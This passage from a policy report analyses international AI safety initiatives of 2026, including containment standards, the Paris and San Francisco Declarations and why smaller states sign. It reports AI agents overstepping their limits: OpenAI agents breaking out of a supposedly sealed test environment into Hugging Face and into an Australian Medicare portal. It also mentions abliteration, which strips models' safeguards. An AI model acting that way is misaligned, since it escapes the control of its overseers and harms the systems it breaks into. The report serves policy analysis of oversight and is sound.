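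The G20 has no permanent staff, no inspectors and no power to bind its members. It normally works by consensus, so an American or Chinese refusal could remove any meaningful principle. The New Delhi Declaration, which left out frontier risk altogether, shows what can happen when a host wants everyone to sign. In November 2025, most G20 members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. Britain could also go ahead without the United States in 2027, but it would then have much the same coalition as the Call, plus China if it agreed.

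The British and Canadian plans would work well together. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board at a summit Britain hosted. Under a British presidency, the G20 could agree on principles and hand them to a Canadian-style board for peer review. Neither government has announced a plan to do this.

#### The scientists' containment body

The proposal closest to the summer's events came from outside government. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the testing of models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public.

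The scientists want developers to start by testing such models on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. They also want independent oversight because they don't think voluntary commitments are enough. They asked everyone who develops or tests these models, including companies and institutes such as UK AISI, to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments.

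Containment is easier to verify than most of what the Call asks for. An inspector can see that a cable connects the test computers to the internet without knowing how capable the model is. The OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that the company believed was sealed, and an outside inspector might have found the flaw. Inspectors would need little access to the model itself, which should make developers less worried about their secrets.

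Air-gapping makes realistic testing harder, however, because many agent tasks involve downloading software or reading websites. Testers have to build a fake internet or accept a less realistic test. One puzzle in the Network's third test failed for this reason, and Zero Energy alone took UK AISI and its partner five months to build. A company racing to release a model will be tempted to open a connection instead. Containment during tests also doesn't prevent a model from causing damage after its release.

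Some people doubt that a new body is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Commission's president had signed the Call three weeks earlier, and it is still legally unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is only testing. Even if Virkkunen is right, the Commission can act only where the European market is affected, so it may have no authority over an agent that breaks into a Kenyan hospital's systems.

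Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not evidence of an existential risk. Woodward and Rogoyski read the Hugging Face attack similarly. This view gives little reason to oppose containment standards, since governments regulate boilers and bridges because of engineering failures. It is a stronger objection to the broader institution the Call proposes, whose thresholds only make sense if the models' abilities are themselves the danger.

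The scientists' body, like the others, would have difficulty getting access to the test environments. These are mostly in California, and an inspector would need either the company's permission or an American law to examine them. In September the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside auditors. If the US government let such auditors use an international containment standard, the body could have an effect without its own inspectors. American officials might accept this more readily than a UN agency, because the auditors would work under an American arrangement.

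### The position in December

By the end of the autumn, Canada's government had reported no further progress on its board. In November Canada had signed the Paris Declaration, which also calls for sharing information on serious incidents, but the declaration was not binding and did not settle what would happen to the board.

On 3 December, days after the attack on Canada's export-control system, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the matter had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". Karadeglija (2026), in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, reported that Solomon did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical. He said "We're working with our allies" but did not name them.

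## The Paris Declaration of November 2026: governments and companies sign one text

On 9 November 2026, heads of government and heads of AI companies signed the same document, the Paris Declaration. At Seoul the two groups had signed separate texts, and only politicians had signed the Call. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty participants, at the Élysée Palace and by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), his office presented the text as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. The joint signature was new, but this claim is generous because sixteen companies had already made promises at Seoul.

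A joint text makes it harder for governments or companies to treat the promises as someone else's responsibility. But the companies had to accept every sentence, which probably affected the wording. Five of the six governments on the shorter list of signatories had also signed the Call, which demanded "mandatory" testing. Seven weeks later in Paris, they accepted a promise by developers to support outside evaluation "where appropriate".

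### Two lists of signatories

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

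The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo. It also lists four civil society supporters, including SaferAI, whose researchers had found the companies' Seoul frameworks vague, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong to include Japan. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, explained on 10 November why his government had not signed. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026), published a day after the Dutch list, also reported that Japan had not signed. The nine states on the list are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting,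 so someone may have copied the list of participants.

Britain and Sierra Leone are harder to rule out. The Canadian government described its list as open to new endorsements and "being updated", so either country could have signed late. But 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) doesn't mention a British signature, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six states and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch list came out. Six is the safer count of states until either government confirms that it signed.

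The published texts also differ by a word. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, but the Canadian government may have posted an earlier draft.

Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and every Chinese developer are missing from both lists. Of the five American developers that Epoch AI considers best-resourced, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google had let UK AISI test Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier, so an objection to outside testing as such probably wasn't why it stayed out. Several companies that signed are far from the frontier, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

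### Shared evaluation and a public repository

Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Most of its contents are still open. Common technical standards and test methods "would" support the framework. The signatories only "recognize" the role that the Network can play and give it no task, money or date.

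Stanciuc noted that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release while both following the common framework.

The promised repository is more concrete. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which "could" contain test tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols.

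The repository would be valuable if its format recorded how each evaluator ran its test. In the Network's first joint exercise, three institutes got different scores for one model on the same arithmetic problems, mainly because of their software settings. If the repository listed only scores, readers could draw false comparisons between them.

The word "non-sensitive" can also be interpreted broadly. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, runs eight tests. Its model does well on seven, but in the eighth a tester gets past the safeguards in an afternoon. Larch publishes the seven good results and withholds the eighth as sensitive. This is defensible because details of the method could help an attacker, but it gives the public too favorable a picture of the model. Larch could disclose that the safeguards failed without describing the method, as UK AISI has done with its own findings. The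 declaration doesn't require this, and the signatories didn't say who decides what is sensitive or who will run the repository.

### What the developers promised

Under the heading of responsibility and accountability, all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. They also accept those authorities' oversight and independent evaluation throughout a model's life.

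This is the strongest sentence in the declaration, but its effect depends on whether such standards exist. In the United States, the government's testing body, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements, so an American company may find few federal standards to comply with. Companies already have to obey binding standards, so the word "recognized" could matter more. If Norway's regulator recognised the Network's guidance on testing, the regulator could remind OpenAI that it had promised strict compliance with recognised standards. The text doesn't settle which country's authorities count, so OpenAI might reply that it meant only those of its home country.

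The developers then commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The only qualification is that the risks must be "known". Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker because they qualify it twice in the same sentence, first with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

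The two uses of "appropriate" leave the decision with the company. "Proportionate" is reasonable, since nobody needs a month of outside testing for a small translation model. The reference to existing practices weakens the commitment most, because a company can read it as a promise to carry on as before. If Larch has never let outsiders test a model before release, it could refuse a government institute and argue from the text that this is consistent with its existing practice, though refusing would be a poor way to "support" evaluation.

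The same words could help outsiders a little when a company has good practices. If Anthropic again withheld a model from UK AISI, the institute could argue that early access was an existing arrangement, but Anthropic could answer that the American government's review was one too. The signatories chose wording that fits both the British tests and the White House's reported request to delay them. The four best-known signatories had also accepted the stricter rules on outside evaluation in the EU's code of practice, and the declaration does not change those rules.

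The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to setting up fail-safe mechanisms that can stop any model operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or used only internally. Because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, this commitment addresses them better than the Call's demand for testing before release. The companies promised only to have these mechanisms, although BetaKit described the promise as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. They named no event that would oblige them to use the mechanisms, and their examples include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as full shutdowns.

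The words "within their control" reflect a real limit. Mistral can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy that a customer has downloaded, that someone has stolen, or that an agent has placed on someone else's computer. A shutdown mechanism would therefore help least if a model had already escaped.

The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people can remove a downloadable model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which means editing its weights so that it stops refusing requests. They agree that addressing this while preserving the benefits of open models is important, but promise no particular step. That wording suits Mistral, which releases downloadable models, and Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing them.

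Policymakers are just as cautious about liability. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. ABC Color reported this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, but no government promised to introduce a bill.

### How much was new for the companies

The table compares the promises with what four of the companies had done or promised before 9 November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral had all promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but Mistral had not published one by the end of 2025.

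| Promise in Paris | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Mistral | New? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Published Risk Reports | Published system cards, though not for every model | Promised public reporting at Seoul | Promised public reporting at Seoul | No |
| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Gave UK AISI early access, but not to Mythos 5.1 | Gave UK AISI early access | Agreed to explore access for Singapore | Accepted the EU code's rules | No |
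| Have a way to stop models, including in training and internal use | Promised at Seoul to stop if risks were intolerable; later dropped its own pledge to pause | Promised at Seoul to stop if risks were intolerable | Same Seoul promise | Same Seoul promise | Partly |
| Work on governance with independent oversight | Promised outside reviews of compliance | Promised responsible staff and resources at Seoul | Same Seoul promise | Same Seoul promise | Mostly the independent oversight |
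| Publish non-sensitive findings in a shared format and repository | Published its own reports; pledged to answer the OECD questionnaire | Published its own reports; pledged to answer the OECD questionnaire | Pledged to answer the OECD questionnaire | Not among the questionnaire's first participants | Yes |
| Share information on serious incidents | Accepted the EU code's deadlines | Accepted the EU code's deadlines | Accepted the EU code's deadlines | Accepted the EU code's deadlines | No |

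The repository is the clearest addition, since the OECD questionnaire already used a common format, but not for test results. The shutdown promise is new mainly because it covers a standing mechanism. The Seoul promise to stop barely addresses how quickly a company could halt an agent outside working hours. Some companies may already have had good mechanisms, since any developer can stop a program on its own servers, but the Paris Declaration made having one a public promise.

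Independent oversight could also become a real change, but the developers say they are "committed to working on" a governance structure that includes it, and that work could go on for years. An early test would be whether OpenAI or Microsoft names an outside body that can see its internal safety decisions.

### Early warning and whistleblowers

The declaration supports information sharing in general terms but does not commit the parties to specific measures. They declare themselves committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alerts essential, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing information in time. They also recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which does not commit them to building one and may not commit them even to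 exploring the idea.

The scope is wider than in the EU's code, whose deadlines apply after a model has contributed to serious harm. The Paris signatories mention "precursor signals", which would cover a near miss, such as an agent that tried to leave a test environment and failed. Such reports could help other developers fix the same weakness before anyone gets hurt. But the declaration sets no deadline for "timely" reporting, so a company that waited a month to report an actual break-in would not clearly have violated it.

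The governments make their clearest promise to whistleblowers. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds for a concern but do not have to prove it.

A government can accept reports from anyone, but it can protect only people its laws reach. If an engineer at a developer in San Francisco tells the Canadian government that her employer has ignored a dangerous test result, Canada can keep her name secret and warn its own agencies. If her employer identifies and dismisses her anyway, she has to rely on American law and her contract. The reporting channels would work better for staff at Cohere in Toronto, Mistral in Paris and the American companies' offices in the signing countries. In the declaration, developers only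 recognise the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers.

### No deadline, overseer or penalty

The Paris Declaration sets no deadline, unlike the Seoul commitments, whose deadline let outsiders count the companies that had missed it. It also creates no body to oversee the signatories and no penalty for breaking a promise. The only overseers it mentions are existing national authorities. Libnanews (2026) likewise found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's statement about the signing.

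CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, according to Stanciuc. SaferAI evidently thought it was worth supporting anyway. Both positions are understandable. Watchdogs can still quote a vague promise that OpenAI signed, but the signatories could have set a date for the repository without giving any regulator new powers.

### What the governments wanted from it

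Macron said he had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. Some of those present, including Japan and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had made no commitments.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, agreed with much of the diagnosis. She told the meeting that misuse for cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges that crossed borders. By her own account, reproduced by ASCII.jp, she said that countries shared the goal of safe frontier AI but could pursue it in various ways, including in how they supervise models. She wanted more international discussion of how to combine innovation with control of the risks. Kihara did not sign for a similar reason. He thought it was too early to prejudge any particular approach.

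The objection is a little odd because the declaration leaves countries so much freedom. It refers to standards that each country's own authorities establish or recognise, and the first foundation it cites is the Hiroshima process, which Japan started. But Japan was reviewing its AI law. On 22 October, according to the Japanese prime minister's office (2026), Kihara had told a government council to leave questions about strengthening AI governance until after the New Year. A promise of "strict compliance" under the "oversight" of national authorities could have looked like an answer to those questions.

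Tokyo also had little time. Kihara said the French government had announced the meeting only late the previous week (Jiji Press, 2026). Takaichi had faced criticism at home for missing a video meeting of G7 leaders in October, so she had a reason to attend even if her officials weren't ready to sign. The short notice may also help explain why so few of the Call's signatories took part.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, put more weight on benefits, such as treatments for cancer and dementia. He offered the other governments UK AISI's expertise and looked ahead to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Libnanews reported. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, welcomed the presence of company leaders in the discussion. The European Union had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan (2026), although three of the six signing states are members. The meeting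 concerned the responsibilities of frontier developers, and the EU is the only authority outside the United States and China with strong legal powers over them.

### The first weeks after the signing

UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra the day after the signing, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model a week later. Both steps fit the declaration, but they came from an existing arrangement, since the institute had spent months preparing its hardest test. By early December there was no public report of a working repository, a common format for results or a new alert system. Four weeks is a short time to build any of these, but it is enough time to name who will build them.

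The most visible follow-up came from Burnham, whose government may not have signed the declaration. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four aims: people keep control of AI and can intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits from AI. The first three overlap considerably with the Paris text.

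Burnham supported his case with a letter from UK AISI, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. This is also a problem for the shutdown promise, because a company that installs a shutdown mechanism now can't be sure it will work on a model much better at getting around restrictions.

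Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for more than his company had promised in Paris. In a November essay, he proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, audits and independent evaluators. A law based on those principles would remove much of the discretion that "where appropriate" gives developers.

Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit. According to 10 Downing Street, UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Paris signatories could adopt those standards as part of the common framework they promised, but Burnham presented the standards as preparation for the new compact.

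## Why smaller and mid-sized states join

Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration gave its signatories new power over developers, yet leaders spent time on both. Some governments also signed a text on AI supply chains with the United States the same autumn. Leaders gave reasons in speeches and posts, but a prime minister who signs to please voters or attract business is unlikely to say so. Their statements therefore show only the reasons they want the public to hear. The texts they signed, and when they signed them, are better evidence of their other motives.

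### Six explanations

Governments may join because foreign models can harm their countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason for supporting the Call. The Straits Times reported that he wrote that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". If harm is the motive, countries that have suffered an incident should join sooner than others and care most about incident reports. But almost every country is exposed, so this motive could explain any signature, and it doesn't explain why Norway launched the Call while South Korea stayed out.

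A government may also want models to test, or people who know how to test them. If this is why states join, the most eager should be those with weak institutes and no agreements with developers, since states that can make their own deals have less need of a declaration. The texts should also offer training or access to models. *‘Revolutionary’: Albo Inks Massive AI Deal* reports that Australia has an agreement with Anthropic that includes joint safety evaluations, and that the company has similar arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain and Japan did not sign the Call, which fits this explanation, but Australia did.

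Political scientists have paid most attention to a third motive, the wish for a say in rules that others would otherwise write. Robert Keohane's *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) defines a middle power as a state whose leaders believe it can't act effectively alone but may have an effect in a small group or through an international institution. Leaders of a small power don't expect it to make much difference even in a small group. On this view, we would expect middle powers to start groups and small powers mostly to join them. We would also expect a state with its own forum to prefer its own text to someone else's.

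Norway and Finland, which started the group, are small countries with a tradition of such initiatives. Christine Ingebritsen argued in *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) that the Nordic countries have gained influence beyond their size by promoting international norms on the environment, peacemaking and aid. The Call looks like another attempt to gain influence this way.

Smaller states have good reason to worry about who writes the rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If those talks produced a common test, other governments might have to accept it without having helped design it.

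Governments may also sign simply because a non-binding text requires almost nothing of them and shows worried voters that they are doing something. If so, vague texts should attract many signatures and strict ones few, and little legislation should follow. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Television interview*, Sarah Ferguson asked Anthony Albanese whether "voter angst" was behind his government's move towards more central control of AI. He didn't answer directly, but said that the change was happening anyway and that the government could either let it take its course or shape it.

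Some states may want to avoid depending on either the United States or China. Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) describes how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise with policies that partly offset one another, because they couldn't be sure how the great powers would behave. A state that hedges over AI would probably favor texts that neither power leads and be wary of texts aimed at one of them.

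The last motive is commercial. If developers have to hire outside evaluators, countries with good testers, auditors and standards bodies will get some of the work. Singapore's ministers are fairly open about wanting this. If this motive explains why states join, we would expect signatories to have such an industry, or a plan for one, and to want standards that other countries accept. That describes Singapore and Britain much better than Moldova.

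A government can have several of these motives at once, and they may differ between ministries. A digital ministry may want test results, while the foreign ministry wants to be included in international discussions.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris signing, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the declaration's text.

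The declaration is about protecting the supply chains behind AI, which it calls "super intelligence". A footnote explains that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence. The signatories agreed on two things to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to those supply chains. They count as sensitive if their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse could pose significant security risks.
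- **Critical infrastructure** covers the ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and digital platforms on which the supply chains depend.

Like the other two declarations, it creates no legal duties. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five: pro-innovation policy; AI adoption; supply-chain cooperation; "safe harbors" and security hubs; and security and resilience.

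In the declaration, the signatories don't ask developers to test their models. They want to prevent thefts such as a foreign spy stealing model weights from Larch, the hypothetical developer. If a Larch model escaped during a test and shut down a port, the working group on security might discuss the attack, because the port would count as critical infrastructure. But the declaration would not have required Larch to contain the model.

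The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts seven founders (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the Commission had signed for the EU, one of the newer members.

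Also in June, the State Department published a list of nearly three dozen countries that had committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported. The text they signed seems to be the one ITIF calls the AI Opportunity Statement, which has 35 signatories. It comes much closer to rivaling the Call than the San Francisco Declaration does, because it takes a position on regulation itself.

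Pax Silica's founders said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country, and the San Francisco text doesn't name China. But Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* described the declaration as written "with China in mind". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### Who signed which text

| States | The Call, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
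|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea | No | No | Yes |
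| United States | No | No | Yes |

The table shows the signatories at each launch. It doesn't count Japan under Paris, because the Dutch list that includes it is almost certainly wrong. No country signed all three texts at their launches, though the Netherlands may have signed them all since. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

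Australia, Singapore and the Emirates supported both the Call, which asks for mandatory testing, and an American security pact that doesn't mention testing. The American government was hostile to demands for mandatory testing. Two days before the Call came out, Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Eight weeks later, his administration signed the pact with these three states, and it reportedly expected more of the Call's signatories to follow. So supporting the Call doesn't seem to have harmed the three states' relations with Washington much, which supports the explanation that states join because signing does them little harm.

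The overlap also suggests that the two texts don't belong to rival camps. Three of the nine smaller and mid-sized states that signed in San Francisco had signed the Call, compared with 17 of the other 182 United Nations members (fewer than one in ten), leaving out the United States and China. Countries active in AI diplomacy probably sign more of everything, so the pact may not have increased their support for the Call, but it evidently didn't put them off.

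Australia, Singapore and the Emirates seem to have secured their place in the American supply chain while asking for more control over the American companies at the end of it. This is a kind of hedging, but not between the United States and China. The San Francisco signatories call themselves "aligned partners", a phrase that a state wanting to keep an equal distance from both powers would have avoided. Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia, is a better candidate for balancing in the strict sense because it signed only the Call, but one text is weak evidence of a strategy.

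Absences are harder to interpret than signatures. Only nine governments, including France as host, took part in the Paris meeting as possible signatories, so Australia's absence doesn't mean it refused to sign. The San Francisco signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", and most of Pax Silica's 25 signatories didn't sign there either.

France and Britain best support the explanation that states join to have a say in the rules, because both wanted rules but in a forum they would lead. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that France's absence from the Call might reflect a wish to initiate a text rather than just sign one. Two days after the Call, at a Security Council meeting that France had arranged, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for global governance of AI. In November, France launched the Paris Declaration,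 which mentions the Call approvingly. Britain preferred to develop standards through its G20 presidency.

### Australia: a break-in as a motive

Australia should be the easiest case for the explanation that states join because of harm from AI. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Albanese said the agent had accessed "both public and non-public files", but a preliminary investigation seemed to confirm that it had compromised no personal information, according to The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026).

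OpenAI notified the government of the data breach on 10 September, and Albanese signed the Call eleven days later. The timing is consistent with the breach influencing his decision, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining. But Albanese announced the breach in New York two days after signing, so public anger about it can't have pushed him to sign, although he may have expected that anger.

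The government had also already been moving in this direction. In July it had created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards, and in *AI in Australia's interests* Prime Minister Albanese spoke of "choosing to shape the future". Before OpenAI's email arrived, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had warned in a speech about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Australia would probably have signed the Call without the breach, but the breach gave Albanese a concrete example for his speech to the General Assembly and a personal grievance with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told Altman that the company had taken "way too long".

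The timing attracted some attention at home. The opposition's deputy leader, Jane Hume, was reluctant to comment when journalists asked her about the disclosure and Albanese's campaign at the UN, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). By then, agents were known to have also entered American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. Albanese called this further proof that countries needed to act together. It is also a problem for the idea that states join because they have been harmed, since the United States had suffered similar break-ins and still rejected the Call.

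Australia wanted investment from the same companies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman and other executives in California in early September to discuss working together on their newest models, and Albanese followed on 18 September. A government that wants AI companies to build in Australia can criticise them more safely in a joint text with twenty other countries than through a law of its own. Australia could also sign the San Francisco Declaration without contradicting anything it had said about OpenAI.

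### Canada: from Davos to the G7

In January 2026, before the summer's break-ins, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the general argument for such coalitions at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that a country negotiating alone with a much stronger one does so from weakness, so middle powers should act together. His reasoning is close to Keohane's definition of a middle power.

In June, policy advisers and advocates met in Ottawa to discuss what a coalition of middle powers could do about AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* traces the discussion to Carney's speech, but one adviser at the meeting complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up. The adviser also doubted that Canada could achieve much alone, saying that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, partly because Canada lacked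 the chips to make such a statement matter.

At the G7 summit in France that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition on AI risks led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would be very different from middle powers uniting against stronger countries. Washington had just stopped the release of Anthropic's most advanced models, which no group of middle powers could have done, so American leadership was the obvious choice if Carney wanted results more than a leading role.

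By September he was less cautious. He proposed his technology stability board and signed the Call, and in November he signed the Paris Declaration. After leaving the trade talks with the United States in August, he may have felt he had less American goodwill to lose. Growing alarm about AI would explain the change equally well, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the events behind them happened at the same time.

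Another participant in Ottawa, an advocate who had recently visited California, claimed that people at the leading American developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they didn't trust their own government. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, and the advocate has an interest in such a coalition. If it's true, Canada has more allies inside the companies than you would expect from its diplomatic weight.

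Canada also has a developer to promote. Before the November budget, Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which then signed the Paris Declaration alongside the government. Speaking to reporters in October about building AI in Canada, he had said the country would not wait for strangers, or people it didn't trust, to decide AI's future "somewhere else". He seems to see a say in the rules and a share of the industry as parts of one policy.

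### Kenya and Sierra Leone: access and skills

Kenya has joined almost all of these initiatives. It endorsed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to the UK government, and signed the ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024. It also belongs to the Network and signed the Call. Such memberships let officials from a country with few AI engineers work with British and Singaporean testers on methods they would struggle to develop alone.

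The Call appears to offer Kenya something too. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for governments to ensure that "countries across all regions" have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. These passages are better evidence of what the organisers thought would attract a country like Kenya than of what its president, William Ruto, wanted. But Kenya does have a specific need, because the Network's testers found weak safeguards in Kiswahili, which a developer in California may not notice without help.

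Sierra Leone doesn't belong to the Network and didn't sign the ministers' statement at Seoul. Its president took part in the Paris meeting, though he may not have signed the resulting text. That text, as the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it, expresses the hope that the Network can make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". The public repository promised in Paris would be the most useful part for Sierra Leone, because an official in Freetown could look up a model's test results before a hospital bought it, even without a laboratory or an agreement with OpenAI.

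If access were a strong reason to sign, more African states should have joined, but only Kenya and South Africa signed the Call at its launch. UK government lists show that Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Seoul, but neither signed this time. The gaps may just reflect whom Støre and Stubb managed to reach in the hurry before the launch. The lack of promised money can't have helped. The Paris and New Delhi summit texts were broader, with much more on access and development, and drew far more countries.

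### India: why a state might stay out

India signed the Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco Declarations and hosted the summit in New Delhi, but it signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. Its government has an obvious interest in who governs AI, so indifference probably doesn't explain why it didn't sign those two.

Relations with Washington are a more plausible explanation. India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, during the week of the New Delhi summit. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described this as another sign that the two countries were repairing their relationship after a turbulent year. Signing a text that Trump was about to attack at the United Nations would have put some of that progress at risk. Australia's experience suggests that the risk was small, but nobody could be sure of this in September.

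India also had a lot to gain from Pax Silica. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), Indian media first presented the initiative as a semiconductor group, while others called it a "club" whose members could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department maintained that it was always more about AI than chips. Either way, a country that wants to build a large AI industry would want to be a member.

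But India doesn't simply follow American policy on AI. In February 2025 it co-chaired the Paris summit and signed the statement that the United States refused to sign. That statement was mostly about opportunity and access, whereas the Call asks for mandatory testing. India may therefore object to mandatory testing itself, perhaps because it fears that expensive tests would hold back its own developers. The declaration from India's own summit doesn't contain the word "safety", which fits this reading.

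South Korea's absence from the Call is more surprising, because it co-chaired the Seoul summit, has an evaluation institute, and is one of the few countries with a binding law on frontier models. Like India, it signed in San Francisco. But not every country that stayed out of the Call joined the American pact. Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, signed none of the three texts of autumn 2026. A government may also stay out because the organisers asked too late or its lawyers needed more time.

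### Signing instead of legislating

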